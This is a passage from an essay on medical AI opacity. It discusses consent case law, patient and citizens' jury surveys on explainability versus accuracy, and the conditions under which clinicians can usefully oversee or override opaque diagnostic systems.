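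Cohen also discusses cases that favour the patient. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man asked for one surgeon, but two of that surgeon's colleagues operated on him instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that he could sue. A clinic that automatically adopts the network's verdicts has arguably replaced the doctor too. In *Moore v. Regents*, the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgment. A hospital might likewise have a financial interest in adopting a network, to save money. But consent cases are mostly about surgery, seldom diagnosis, and Cohen concludes that failing to mention AI will usually not break the law. A claim is more plausible if the doctor misled a patient who asked, the system was especially opaque, it largely made the decision, or the hospital used it to cut costs.

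Little had changed five years later. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that there was limited case law and that, in most cases, consent doctrine did not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI.

These cases are poor evidence about whether opacity by itself invalidates consent, because a patient who sues over consent normally has to show that she was injured by a risk the doctor didn't disclose. If the network was right and the biopsy went well, she has no such claim, however little she understood. The lack of a legal claim doesn't settle whether her consent was *morally* valid.

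### A patient who asks why

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque systems conflict with an ideal of medicine in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. They assume that AI will eventually outperform doctors, and that doctors who know this should normally follow its advice. In their example, a highly accurate network gives a patient called Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The network draws on hundreds of variables, and researchers cannot even guess at a biological reason for its predictions. When Mary asks why her own risk is so high, her doctor cannot tell her.

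In a second version of the case, the network recommends removing both of Mary's breasts and gives low odds to chemotherapy and hormonal treatment. Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but cannot explain why the network gives her preferred treatment such low odds. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she lacks understanding she needs to decide rationally.

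Other writers reach similar conclusions by starting from the doctor's duties. Cohen discusses a "transparency standard" that Howard Brody proposed in 1989, under which a doctor obtains consent by thinking aloud in language the patient can follow. Cohen points out that this could require the doctor to admit that she relies on a system she cannot explain, to give her grounds for relying on it, or to explain how it reached its conclusion. Only the last requirement would rule out using an opaque network.

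An explanation can also benefit a patient apart from its effect on her choice. It may help her accept an upsetting diagnosis, give her some dignity in a situation she cannot control, and persuade her to continue an unpleasant treatment. Doctors therefore have good reason to explain what they can. But a patient may still give valid consent without these benefits, so they do not show that opacity makes consent invalid.

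Mary's second question is harder to dismiss, because the answer might change what she ought to choose. Suppose the network gives the hormonal treatment low odds because women with records like hers often stop taking the tablets. If Mary has never missed a dose of any medicine, she has reason to think her own odds are better. If the low figure reflects the biology of her tumour, she has no such reason. Even if the network's figures are accurate on average, she could still be unable to tell which explanation applies to her.

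A readable model would help Mary with this, since she could see that missed prescriptions had counted against the treatment. It might not give her the biological explanation that Bjerring and Busch also have in mind. The clinic's scoring rule gives two points to a lopsided mole, but it includes no explanation of why lopsided moles are more often malignant. Part of Mary's problem is ignorance about cancer, which she would share with the patients of any doctor who used a readable but purely statistical rule.

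### Medicines that nobody understands

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and set out the arguments and replies in tables. They found no consensus and no trend over time.

Those who reject requiring patients to know how an AI reached its answer point out that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works, only what its risks and benefits are. Doctors use lithium for mood disorders, metformin for diabetes and gastric bypass surgery for obesity, although researchers do not fully understand how any of them works. If patients can validly consent to these treatments, it seems unfair to hold a neural network to a stricter standard.

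Bjerring and Busch answer that a doctor who prescribes such a drug can still tell the patient something useful. She knows the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials and how they fared. A network might have relied on a mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, and that mixture would make no sense to anyone even if researchers could extract it. One author whom Blackman and Veerapen quote adds that a doctor knows which facts about a patient led her to prescribe lithium. She also would not prescribe it to someone whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials, according to the same author.

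Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a network's training data in the same way. They are right, but the comparison with drugs has another weakness. Doctors don't fully understand what lithium does in the body, but they can explain why they chose it, because the patient has a mood disorder and lithium helped people with that disorder in trials. Mary's doctor cannot give the reasons for preferring one treatment to another when she follows the network.

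Blackman and Veerapen offer a closer comparison, to doctors who diagnose an *idiopathic* condition (one with no known cause) or make a diagnosis of *exclusion* by ruling everything else out. Patients then consent to treatment, and Blackman and Veerapen found nobody who worried about it, so they suspect that objecting to opaque AI is a double standard. But even when the cause of an illness is unknown, a doctor who makes a diagnosis of exclusion can explain her reasoning by listing what she ruled out, and the patient can ask whether she considered some other disease.

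They also argue that a doctor either uses the network alongside other knowledge, and can explain her recommendation without explaining the network's, or has nothing else to go on, and couldn't assess the network's explanation anyway. The first half of this argument is persuasive, and it covers the skin clinic, where the doctor can look at the mole herself and tell the patient what worries her about it. The second half doesn't always hold, because a doctor with no opinion about a lesion would still know something was wrong if she learned that the network had responded to a pen mark beside it.

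### Consent based on a track record

The University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025) summarises the philosopher Sam Director's distinction between two kinds of consent. In *first-order* consent, the patient can learn the clinical reasoning behind the diagnosis and recommendation. In *higher-order* consent, she might not learn how the AI reached its conclusion, but she learns how reliable it is. Director argues that higher-order consent is compatible with opaque AI and morally worthwhile. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* similarly defends an adapted form of consent that does not depend on making black boxes transparent.

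Whether this is enough matters because, if only first-order consent were valid, doctors might have to do without many useful systems. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) calls explainable AI an unattainable promise for medical consent. *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) notes that readable models may be impossible for large language models.

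Higher-order consent is hardest to achieve when a patient differs from the people on whom researchers tested the system. Suppose the skin network caught 950 of the 1,000 melanomas in its test. Only 20 of the 1,000 were in organ transplant patients taking drugs to suppress their immune systems, and the network caught 12 of those. A doctor who told a transplant patient that the network catches 95% of melanomas would mislead her badly, even though that was the overall test result. The network caught only 60% of the melanomas in patients like her, and with just 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

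She can still give higher-order consent if the doctor tells her this. She might ask for a biopsy even though the network classified her mole as harmless. A readable rule would not have spared her the problem, because nothing in its four lines shows that it works less well after a transplant. She needs better test results, and an explanation of the output would be a poor substitute.

Sometimes, though, test results don't reveal a model's flaw. Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a well-known case in which a model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better in the records because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. A patient with asthma might live in a town with no intensive care unit, and her doctor might plan to send her home because the model rates her risk as low. The model's record on asthma patients would look excellent because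 those in the test data had received the extra care. Her doctor could quote that record in good faith, and she would consent based on a figure that did not apply to her.

Researchers noticed the pattern because they could read the model. They could have missed it in an opaque one, just as they could miss a model's reliance on the pen marks in the skin photographs. A patient who consents because of a model's track record therefore depends on testers having looked for such flaws, but that dependence doesn't make her consent defective if the model has no such flaws.

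### Whose priorities does a recommendation follow?

Even a recommendation with no factual errors can be wrong for the patient, because ranking treatments involves deciding what matters. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall warned that a system might put longer life ahead of less suffering without the patient having a say.

Suppose one treatment would give a patient 30 months to live, 12 of them with severe side effects, and another would give her 22 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A simple way to compare them is to subtract a penalty *w* for each bad month:

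first treatment: 30 − 12*w*  
second treatment: 22 − 2*w*

A system that considers only survival sets *w* at zero and recommends the first treatment. The two treatments tie when *w* is 0.8. A patient who thinks a month of severe side effects is worth nothing sets *w* at 1, which gives the first treatment 18 and the second 20, so she should choose the second. If her doctor says only that the system recommends the first and is highly reliable, she may agree to a treatment she would have refused had she known that the system was reliable at picking the treatment that maximizes survival, whatever the side effects.

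This threatens consent more seriously than ignorance of how a network works, because patients are entitled to make this kind of choice. Bjerring and Busch think that doctor and patient can handle conflicts of values by looking for another treatment, but they must first notice the conflict. Blackman and Veerapen's tables include the argument that a patient loses her autonomy once a system's probabilities become prescriptions, along with the reply that the fault then lies in the lack of choice, not the algorithm's opacity.

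The reply is right about the simplest cases. Developers choose what a system aims at and can say what they chose, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The doctor could also ignore the ranking and show the patient the expected months of life and the side effects separately. Cohen describes an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white ones, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The harm came from the choice of target, which the developers could have stated in a sentence. But few patients or doctors would have foreseen its effects, and Cohen thinks regulators are better placed than patients to catch such problems.

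Complexity is a bigger problem when nobody chose the model's priorities. A network trained on doctors' past recommendations may learn their habits, such as sparing older patients harsh treatments that some of them would have wanted. Its developers could truthfully say that they trained it to imitate good doctors, yet not know how much weight it gives to a month of comfort for an eighty-year-old. A readable model would at least show the points it assigns for age. Opacity can therefore hide something material to the patient's choice even when the system perfectly predicts what experienced doctors would advise. The patient could protect herself by insisting on a separate prediction for each outcome, but not by consenting to the recommendation because it is accurate.

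### Being told that AI was involved

Concealing the *use* of AI is a different problem from being unable to explain how it works. A doctor might conceal that she used a published scoring rule, or disclose that she relied on a network nobody can explain. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2025) uses the term "disclosure thesis" for the view that doctors have a moral duty to reveal their use of such systems, and quotes Ursin and colleagues' claim that silence may be a form of deceit.

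Some ethicists defend the thesis by arguing that a doctor must mention a risk of using AI if it is serious or likely enough to matter to a reasonable patient. An attacker could alter a scan too subtly for anyone to see and make a network classify healthy tissue as malignant. A network may work less well for groups that are poorly represented in its training data. Its prediction may also depend, as the pneumonia model's did, on the patient getting care that she won't receive. Doctors don't disclose their own prejudices, but patients already know that people are biased and may think that machines aren't.

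These are reasons to warn patients, but the doctor can give the warning without explaining the network. She can tell a transplant patient that the system has hardly ever been tried on people like her, just as she can warn of a rare reaction to an anaesthetic that she cannot predict. Disclosure also has drawbacks. Cohen notes that too many warnings make it hard for patients to tell serious risks from trivial ones, and that mentioning AI might frighten some of them away from good advice. Gerke suggests that the duty to explain should grow with the AI's influence on the decision. That seems sensible, since a patient has more reason to ask about a system that chose her operation than about one that reminded her doctor to check a blood result.

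*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* argues that patients should decide whether doctors use AI in their care at all. If accuracy alone determines whether AI is used, it argues, medicine has only moved paternalism from doctors to machines. Under its proposal, a patient who accepts an opaque system would knowingly "consent to uninformed consent" and take on some responsibility for a bad outcome.

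A competent adult can choose to proceed without knowing everything, but it is much less clear that her choice should make her responsible for the system's faults. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that a hospital cannot make an unsafe or untested tool acceptable by getting patients to agree to it. Patients cannot assess the evidence, and many sign long forms unread because the clinic will not treat them otherwise. Spector-Bagdady and London hold that hospitals must first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask whether its use is a matter for individual choice. A patient can decline to talk to a mental health chatbot before her first therapy appointment, but neither she nor her doctor can typically opt out of an automated alert system that checks every patient's records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction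 to infection.

### Decisions that nobody consents to

Even hospitals do not seek consent for everything, as the sepsis alert shows, and institutions outside medicine often do not seek it at all. A bank may ask an applicant's permission to look at her records, but it does not need her consent to turn her down. Police do not ask residents before using a network to decide which streets to patrol. Cohen warns against applying ideas from one setting to the other, because what the state owes people when it imprisons them or stops their benefits is quite different from what a doctor owes a patient who seeks help. A patient can get a second opinion and refuse the treatment, whereas a convicted person has to appeal.

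Like the defendant awaiting a decision on bail, the residents never gave any consent that opacity could invalidate, so they need other grounds for objecting to the patrols. If the police replaced the network with a four-line rule and posted it on every street corner, the residents still would not have consented to it.

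## What do people want to know before they agree?

Whether patients need to know how a neural network reached its answer is a moral question, but researchers can ask them whether they want to know. Researchers have to compare the answers with ordinary consent, which is far from perfect. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that many patients sign long consent forms without reading them. A patient who agrees to a biopsy without knowing how the network reached its answer may understand as much as one who agrees because her doctor dislikes the look of a mole.

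Most patients also know little about AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 13% had never heard of AI, and another 59% said they knew only a little, for example from a television documentary. A clinic that wanted to explain its network would usually have to start with the basics of AI.

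### Valuing an explanation and giving it up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only recommended them. In larger samples chosen to represent each country, the average rating across all the uses was about 3.7.

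Another study comes close to testing whether opacity matters by itself. Participants rated how important an explanation was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Their ratings dropped only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average never went below 3.72. This suggests that people wanted explanations for more than protection against mistakes, since otherwise the ratings should have dropped sharply. But even the most accurate system was wrong one time in ten, so participants could still have wanted an explanation to help them judge whether their own result was a mistake.

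In two other studies, Nussberger and colleagues asked participants to move a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants preferred accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. Other participants had rated explanations as most important in these same conditions. The two results are compatible, because a patient with a serious illness may care more about her surgeon's manner than a patient with a minor illness does, and still choose a brusque surgeon who offers better odds of survival.

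The preference for accuracy was modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so individual answers varied widely. The slider may also have favoured accuracy, since a system that is not at all accurate is useless even if it is fully explainable. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which might have made it more attractive. In the larger of the two studies, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small.

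### Patients, job applicants and offenders

People also want different things from different kinds of decision. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they chose between three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, one matched the experts and explained itself partly, and one beat the experts but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

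| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The forced choice does not fully explain the difference between medicine and criminal justice. When the jurors rated how important it was for a person to receive an explanation, 26 called it very or fairly important in criminal justice, but only 10 did for a stroke.

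The jurors' reasons help explain this. On kidney transplants, one group remarked that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was always one best person for the job, so they cared less about accuracy, and they thought feedback would help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they hoped an explanation would show offenders what to work on. These last two reasons are close to Vaassen's argument that people need to know the criteria in order to plan. That argument applies much less to a diagnosis, though a few jurors thought an explanation might help a patient avoid a second stroke.

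Jurors also worried more about biased data outside medicine than within it, and saw explanations as a way to catch it. To that extent they were objecting to bias, which opacity can hide, and good testing might have reassured them.

The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or a convicted offender. The sample was also small, at 36 people. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

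### Seventy per cent of hospital patients

Busch and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in medicine. They asked patients, "Suppose an AI makes a diagnosis. What would you prefer?" The options were "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible (explainable AI)" and "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible". Of the 12,563 who answered, 70.2% chose explainable AI, ranging from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

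Busch and colleagues describe this as a preference for transparency even with a slight loss of accuracy, but the patients never learned how large the loss was. "High" and "higher" sound close together, so a patient could reasonably have thought she was giving up one correct diagnosis in a thousand. She might have answered differently if it had been one in ten. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry knew that the fully explained system performed worse than a human expert and that the unexplained one performed better. This difference in what participants knew could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

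The sample was large but not representative. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, and about half came from radiology departments. Patients who felt too ill or uninterested to fill one in are missing, and a larger sample collected the same way would miss them too.

### What a conjoint survey measures

Two other surveys used conjoint analysis, a method in which people choose between whole packages of features and researchers work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people in Singapore to imagine going into hospital and to pick one of three AI systems to help with their diagnosis and treatment. This invented example uses the survey's own features:

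| Feature | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | A diagnosis | A diagnosis | A treatment |
| Used for | Minor and severe illness | Minor and severe illness | Minor illness |
| Explanation | Like a doctor's | None possible | Not like a doctor's |
| Quality | As good as a doctor's | Much better than a doctor's | Somewhat better than a doctor's |
| Who is responsible | The doctor | The doctor | The AI system |
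| Tested for discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |

Systems 1 and 2 differ only in explanation and quality. Someone who picks System 1 has therefore given up a large improvement in quality for an explanation like a doctor's. Her choice does not show how close the decision was, or what she would do if System 2 were only somewhat better than a doctor. After many choices between different packages, a statistical program can estimate a number of points for each level of each feature, so that packages with more points are the ones people tend to choose. The importance of a feature is the gap between its best and worst levels, as a share of all the gaps added together:

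importance = (points for best level − points for worst level) ÷ (sum of these gaps for all features)

In Toh and colleagues' Singapore survey, responsibility ranked first at 31.5%, because people wanted the doctor to answer for the system's suggestions. Explainability followed at 27.7%, and testing for discrimination at 15.9%. Quality got only about 9%. The earlier Danish survey that they adapted produced a similar ranking.

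The worst quality on offer in the Singaporean survey was "as good as a doctor's", so nobody had to accept a bad system to get an explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that Singaporeans care three times as much about explanations as about correct diagnoses. Suppose that the gaps between the highest- and lowest-rated levels of each feature add up to 100 points, of which quality accounts for 9 and explainability for 28. If the survey had also offered a system much worse than a doctor, and people had rated that level 40 points below the previous worst, the gap for quality would have grown to 49 points out of 140. Quality's importance would then have been 35% and explainability's 20%, although nobody's preferences had changed. A similar American survey (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*) included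 some systems that were worse than a general practitioner. Performance mattered most in that survey, though explainability was not among the features.

The other survey, on skin cancer, covered 178 patients and 115 dermatologists. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, contrast its results with the juries' votes. Patients gave explainability an importance of 27% and diagnostic accuracy 21%, while dermatologists gave explainability 20% and accuracy 33%. About 42% of the patients would not accept a system if neither they nor the doctor could follow how it reached its assessment.

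This result is harder to dismiss than the one from Singapore, because some of the systems were less accurate than the average dermatologist. But the least explainable system gave no reasons for individual cases, and its clinical trial had also failed to show that it attended to biologically relevant structures. Patients who read that could suspect that it relied on irrelevant features such as pen marks, so part of the weight they gave to explainability may have been a worry about accuracy. Many respondents had had melanoma themselves, so they may not be typical of patients at a skin clinic.

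### From wanting an explanation to using one

A conjoint survey can in principle isolate the effect of opacity, because it estimates how much people value an explanation when quality stays the same. By that measure, people in Singapore clearly preferred the system that a doctor could explain, as most people probably would if they had to give up nothing for the explanation. But they may have doubted that an unexplained system was as good. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey by Benda and colleagues in which 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was over 98% accurate, and 76.6% with one that was 90% accurate. Fear of error evidently accounts for some of the discomfort. It is unclear whether it accounts for the rest, because even the more accurate system made some mistakes.

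When patients can ask what they like, many of their questions are about things other than how the AI works. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online discussions with 42 American patients about four tools for heart care and monitoring after surgery, including a smartwatch and a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. The patients wanted to know who made the tool, what it was for, how accurate it had been and what its limits were. One wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests". A clinic could answer all of these questions about a network that nobody can explain, and Director's higher-order consent would require much of this information.

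Of the same 42 patients, 31 also thought it important that their doctor or other provider explain how they had reached a decision based on the AI's result. The doctor at the skin clinic could meet much of this demand by giving her own reasons for recommending a biopsy.

All these people gave opinions about hypothetical systems, and none of the studies tested whether an explanation improves a patient's decision to consent. Researchers could test this by offering patients the same treatments with and without an explanation of the AI's recommendation, then checking who could describe the risks, who noticed when the recommendation conflicted with their own priorities, and who still agreed with their choice a month later. An explanation might improve all three results, or it might only make patients feel better informed. Until someone runs such an experiment, the surveys are good evidence that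 patients would like explanations but very weak evidence that consent is defective without them.

### Hearing that AI was used

In the discussions that Stroud and colleagues ran, 28 of the 42 patients also thought it important that their care team tell them about every use of AI. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but a larger experiment has tested how patients react to being told.

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues showed replies to imaginary patient messages to 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. The messages were about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A person wrote some of the replies and a language model wrote the others. Each reply was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written,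 or left unlabeled. Some labels were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

Participants were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the human ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Regardless of who wrote a reply, they were 0.13 points less satisfied when it was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when it had no label. These label differences were small, with about 78% satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 82% for a human label and 81% for no label. The effect of the label did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

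Doctors therefore have little reason to hide their use of AI for fear of upsetting patients, at least in messages like these. But the experiment measured reactions to AI rather than to opacity, since no participant learned anything about how the language model worked.

Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing the AI's involvement. The most popular, which a third of the 893 respondents put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". In the experiment, however, doctors had made only minimal changes to the language model's replies. A patient who read that sentence above one of those replies would probably think Dr. T. had written most of it.

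## Can a person oversee a system they do not understand?

A patient who cannot judge the skin clinic's network relies on her doctor to catch its mistakes. But the doctor also cannot explain why the network flagged one mole and passed another, which raises the question of what the doctor's checking adds.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and gives four conditions for doing it effectively. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. She needs *epistemic access*, knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and see what would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out. She also needs *fitting intentions*, because someone who doesn't care about the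 risk won't make the effort.

An overseer can fail on any of these. A stop button may be broken. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving cars will get distracted because almost nothing ever happens. A racist who supervises university admissions software could mark down the people of colour it ranks highly. A person with only a few seconds to respond may fail to understand a warning or to reach the button. Sterz and colleagues add that people who have to file a report after every override may avoid overriding the system if they doubt they could explain their decision.

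Opacity directly affects only epistemic access. On this account, an overseer must know enough to reduce the risk, which does not require fully understanding the system. Explanations might help her, as might practice on the system's past errors or expertise in the subject. Clinicians disagree about how much information they need. In the interviews for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, some complained that they lacked useful information about how a model worked, while others found what they received too technical. One said that doctors would not have to understand everything.

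What the overseer needs to know also depends on whether she is judging a single case or the system's overall record. To judge the record, the clinic can compare the network's outputs with biopsy results and follow up the patients whose moles it judged benign. If missed melanomas rise from two a month to nine after a new camera arrives, the clinic should stop using the network, and it can make that decision without knowing anything about the network's weights. Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring performance as a separate task from oversight, but monitoring lets people notice that a system is unsuitable and stop it.

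But monitoring comes too late for the patients whose melanomas revealed the fault, and some outcomes are never known. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. So someone may also have to catch errors case by case, and opacity could hinder that more than it hinders monitoring.

### When overriding helps

Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right with probability *p*. An overseer who overrides it flips the answer. Her hit rate *H* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overrides, and her false alarm rate *F* is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. Then:

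accuracy under oversight = *p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*H*

The first term counts the correct outputs she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong outputs she repairs. Without her, accuracy is simply *p*. She therefore improves matters only if (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *pF*, which is the same as:

*H*/*F* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the network is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. In 1,000 cases the network makes 50 errors, and different overseers would do as follows:

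| Overseer | *H* | *F* | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Less careful | 0.40 | 0.04 | 20 | 38 | 93.2% |
| More careful | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 19 | 95.1% |
| Has evidence of her own | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |

The less careful overseer catches 40% of the errors and interferes with only 4% of the correct answers, but the patients would be better off without her. The system gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so she helps only if the share of errors she catches is more than 19 times the share of correct answers she spoils, and it is only 10 times. That threshold is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. Accurate systems are therefore hard to improve case by case, whether or not anyone understands how they work.

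Overriding a correct output can do great harm. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, mention an accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which somebody overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose the doctor re-examines only the moles that the network has classed as harmless, and a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the network is right about 95% of these moles, she needs a ratio of only 1.9. Even the less careful overseer, whose ratio is 10, would then do more good than harm.

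Opacity does not appear in the formula. Two systems with the same accuracy, and the same *H* and *F*, end up equally accurate under oversight. Whether a doctor can read a model therefore affects accuracy only if reading it helps her catch more errors or overrule fewer correct answers. It could well help. If she sees that the scoring rule gave a perfectly round mole two points for being lopsided, she will spot the mistake at once. But a plausible explanation could also lead her to drop a sound objection, and only experiments can show which happens more often.

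An overseer can also improve her ratio without any explanation. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A security officer reviews the video, sees that he has no weapon, and does nothing. She doesn't know why the system was wrong and doesn't need to. The doctor at the skin clinic can likewise look at the mole under magnification and ask whether it has grown, which the network cannot detect from one photograph. The last overseer in the table does better for a similar reason.

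The overseer's evidence helps most if it is independent of the network's. A judge who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it, and Sterz and colleagues mention showing overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds. This takes time, and it assumes the overseer can form a view. An overseer who can only guess will override right and wrong outputs at the same rate. Her ratio is then 1, so she worsens any system that is right more than half the time.

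### Can a doctor know what an opaque system tells her?

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) discusses a doctor who uses a reliable but opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The paper argues that even if the prediction is correct, the doctor doesn't *know* whether the cancer will return, because the system could have malfunctioned, he can't check its output, and a great deal depends on it. From his point of view, his belief could easily have been false, so he is lucky that it is true.

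The argument relies on what philosophers call a safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Schmidt and colleagues use a version that takes the doctor's own perspective into account, and hold that his evidence that the system is generally reliable isn't enough to meet it.

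This describes well what it is like to depend on something one cannot check, but it is less clear that opacity is to blame. If a published formula predicted recurrence equally well and was wrong equally often, a belief based on its answer could just as easily be false. The doctor could, however, redo the formula's calculation and discover that the software had misplaced a decimal point. With the network, he would need another way to detect a malfunction. Running it every morning on old cases with known outcomes, for example, would make his belief safer without making the network less opaque.

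A doctor may not need knowledge in this sense. Doctors routinely treat patients based on probabilities, and a well-founded belief that the risk is about 30% can be enough to act on.

### Relying on a good record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system's results because a reliable process produced them, even if nobody follows the calculation. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. To gather evidence of reliability, developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, test whether the results are merely an artefact of how they built the model, look at how similar systems have succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the system.

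Durán and Jongsma also object that explanations only move the problem. Suppose a second program produces a heat map that highlights the border of a mole. Unless the doctor has a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque as the network, the map gives her no reason to think that the network responded to the border. This is a strong objection to untested post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to the scoring rule, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

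The philosopher Alex John London defended reliance on proven accuracy in a 2019 paper. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. It holds that a doctor may use the output of an opaque system that has passed tests like those required of drugs and medical devices, and its supporters compare such systems to drugs like lithium. Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. Holm's objection, like Bjerring and Busch's argument, concerns consent, and it doesn't show that a doctor with an explanation would catch more errors.

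London, Durán and Jongsma give good reasons to use a well-tested network, but those reasons don't show that a doctor who uses it is overseeing it. If her only evidence about a mole is that the network is usually right, she should accept every output. She then rejects none of the network's wrong outputs and none of its correct ones, so the final accuracy is the same as the network's. She has done nothing wrong, but the clinic should not tell patients that her signature protects them.

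Durán and Jongsma give doctors a different job, deciding what to do about a result. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. The algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which choice is right. A doctor can make this choice well without knowing how the algorithm works, but she is not checking its prediction when she does.

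### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

Suppose a doctor has decided on one treatment, and then an opaque model with a better record than most doctors recommends another. Lim and colleagues think this puts her in a painful dilemma. If she keeps to her own view, she knowingly chooses the treatment that is probably worse. If she defers, she abandons her judgment without learning what was wrong with it, which they regard as a possible loss of integrity.

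Suppose the doctor at the skin clinic is right about 85% of moles and the network about 95%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 185 times, and the network would be right in 77% of those disagreements. If she always kept her own answer, the final accuracy would stay at 85% and the network would not improve it. She should usually defer to the network unless she has unusually good evidence about a particular mole. The worry about integrity seems overstated here, since changing one's mind in light of better evidence is part of good judgment.

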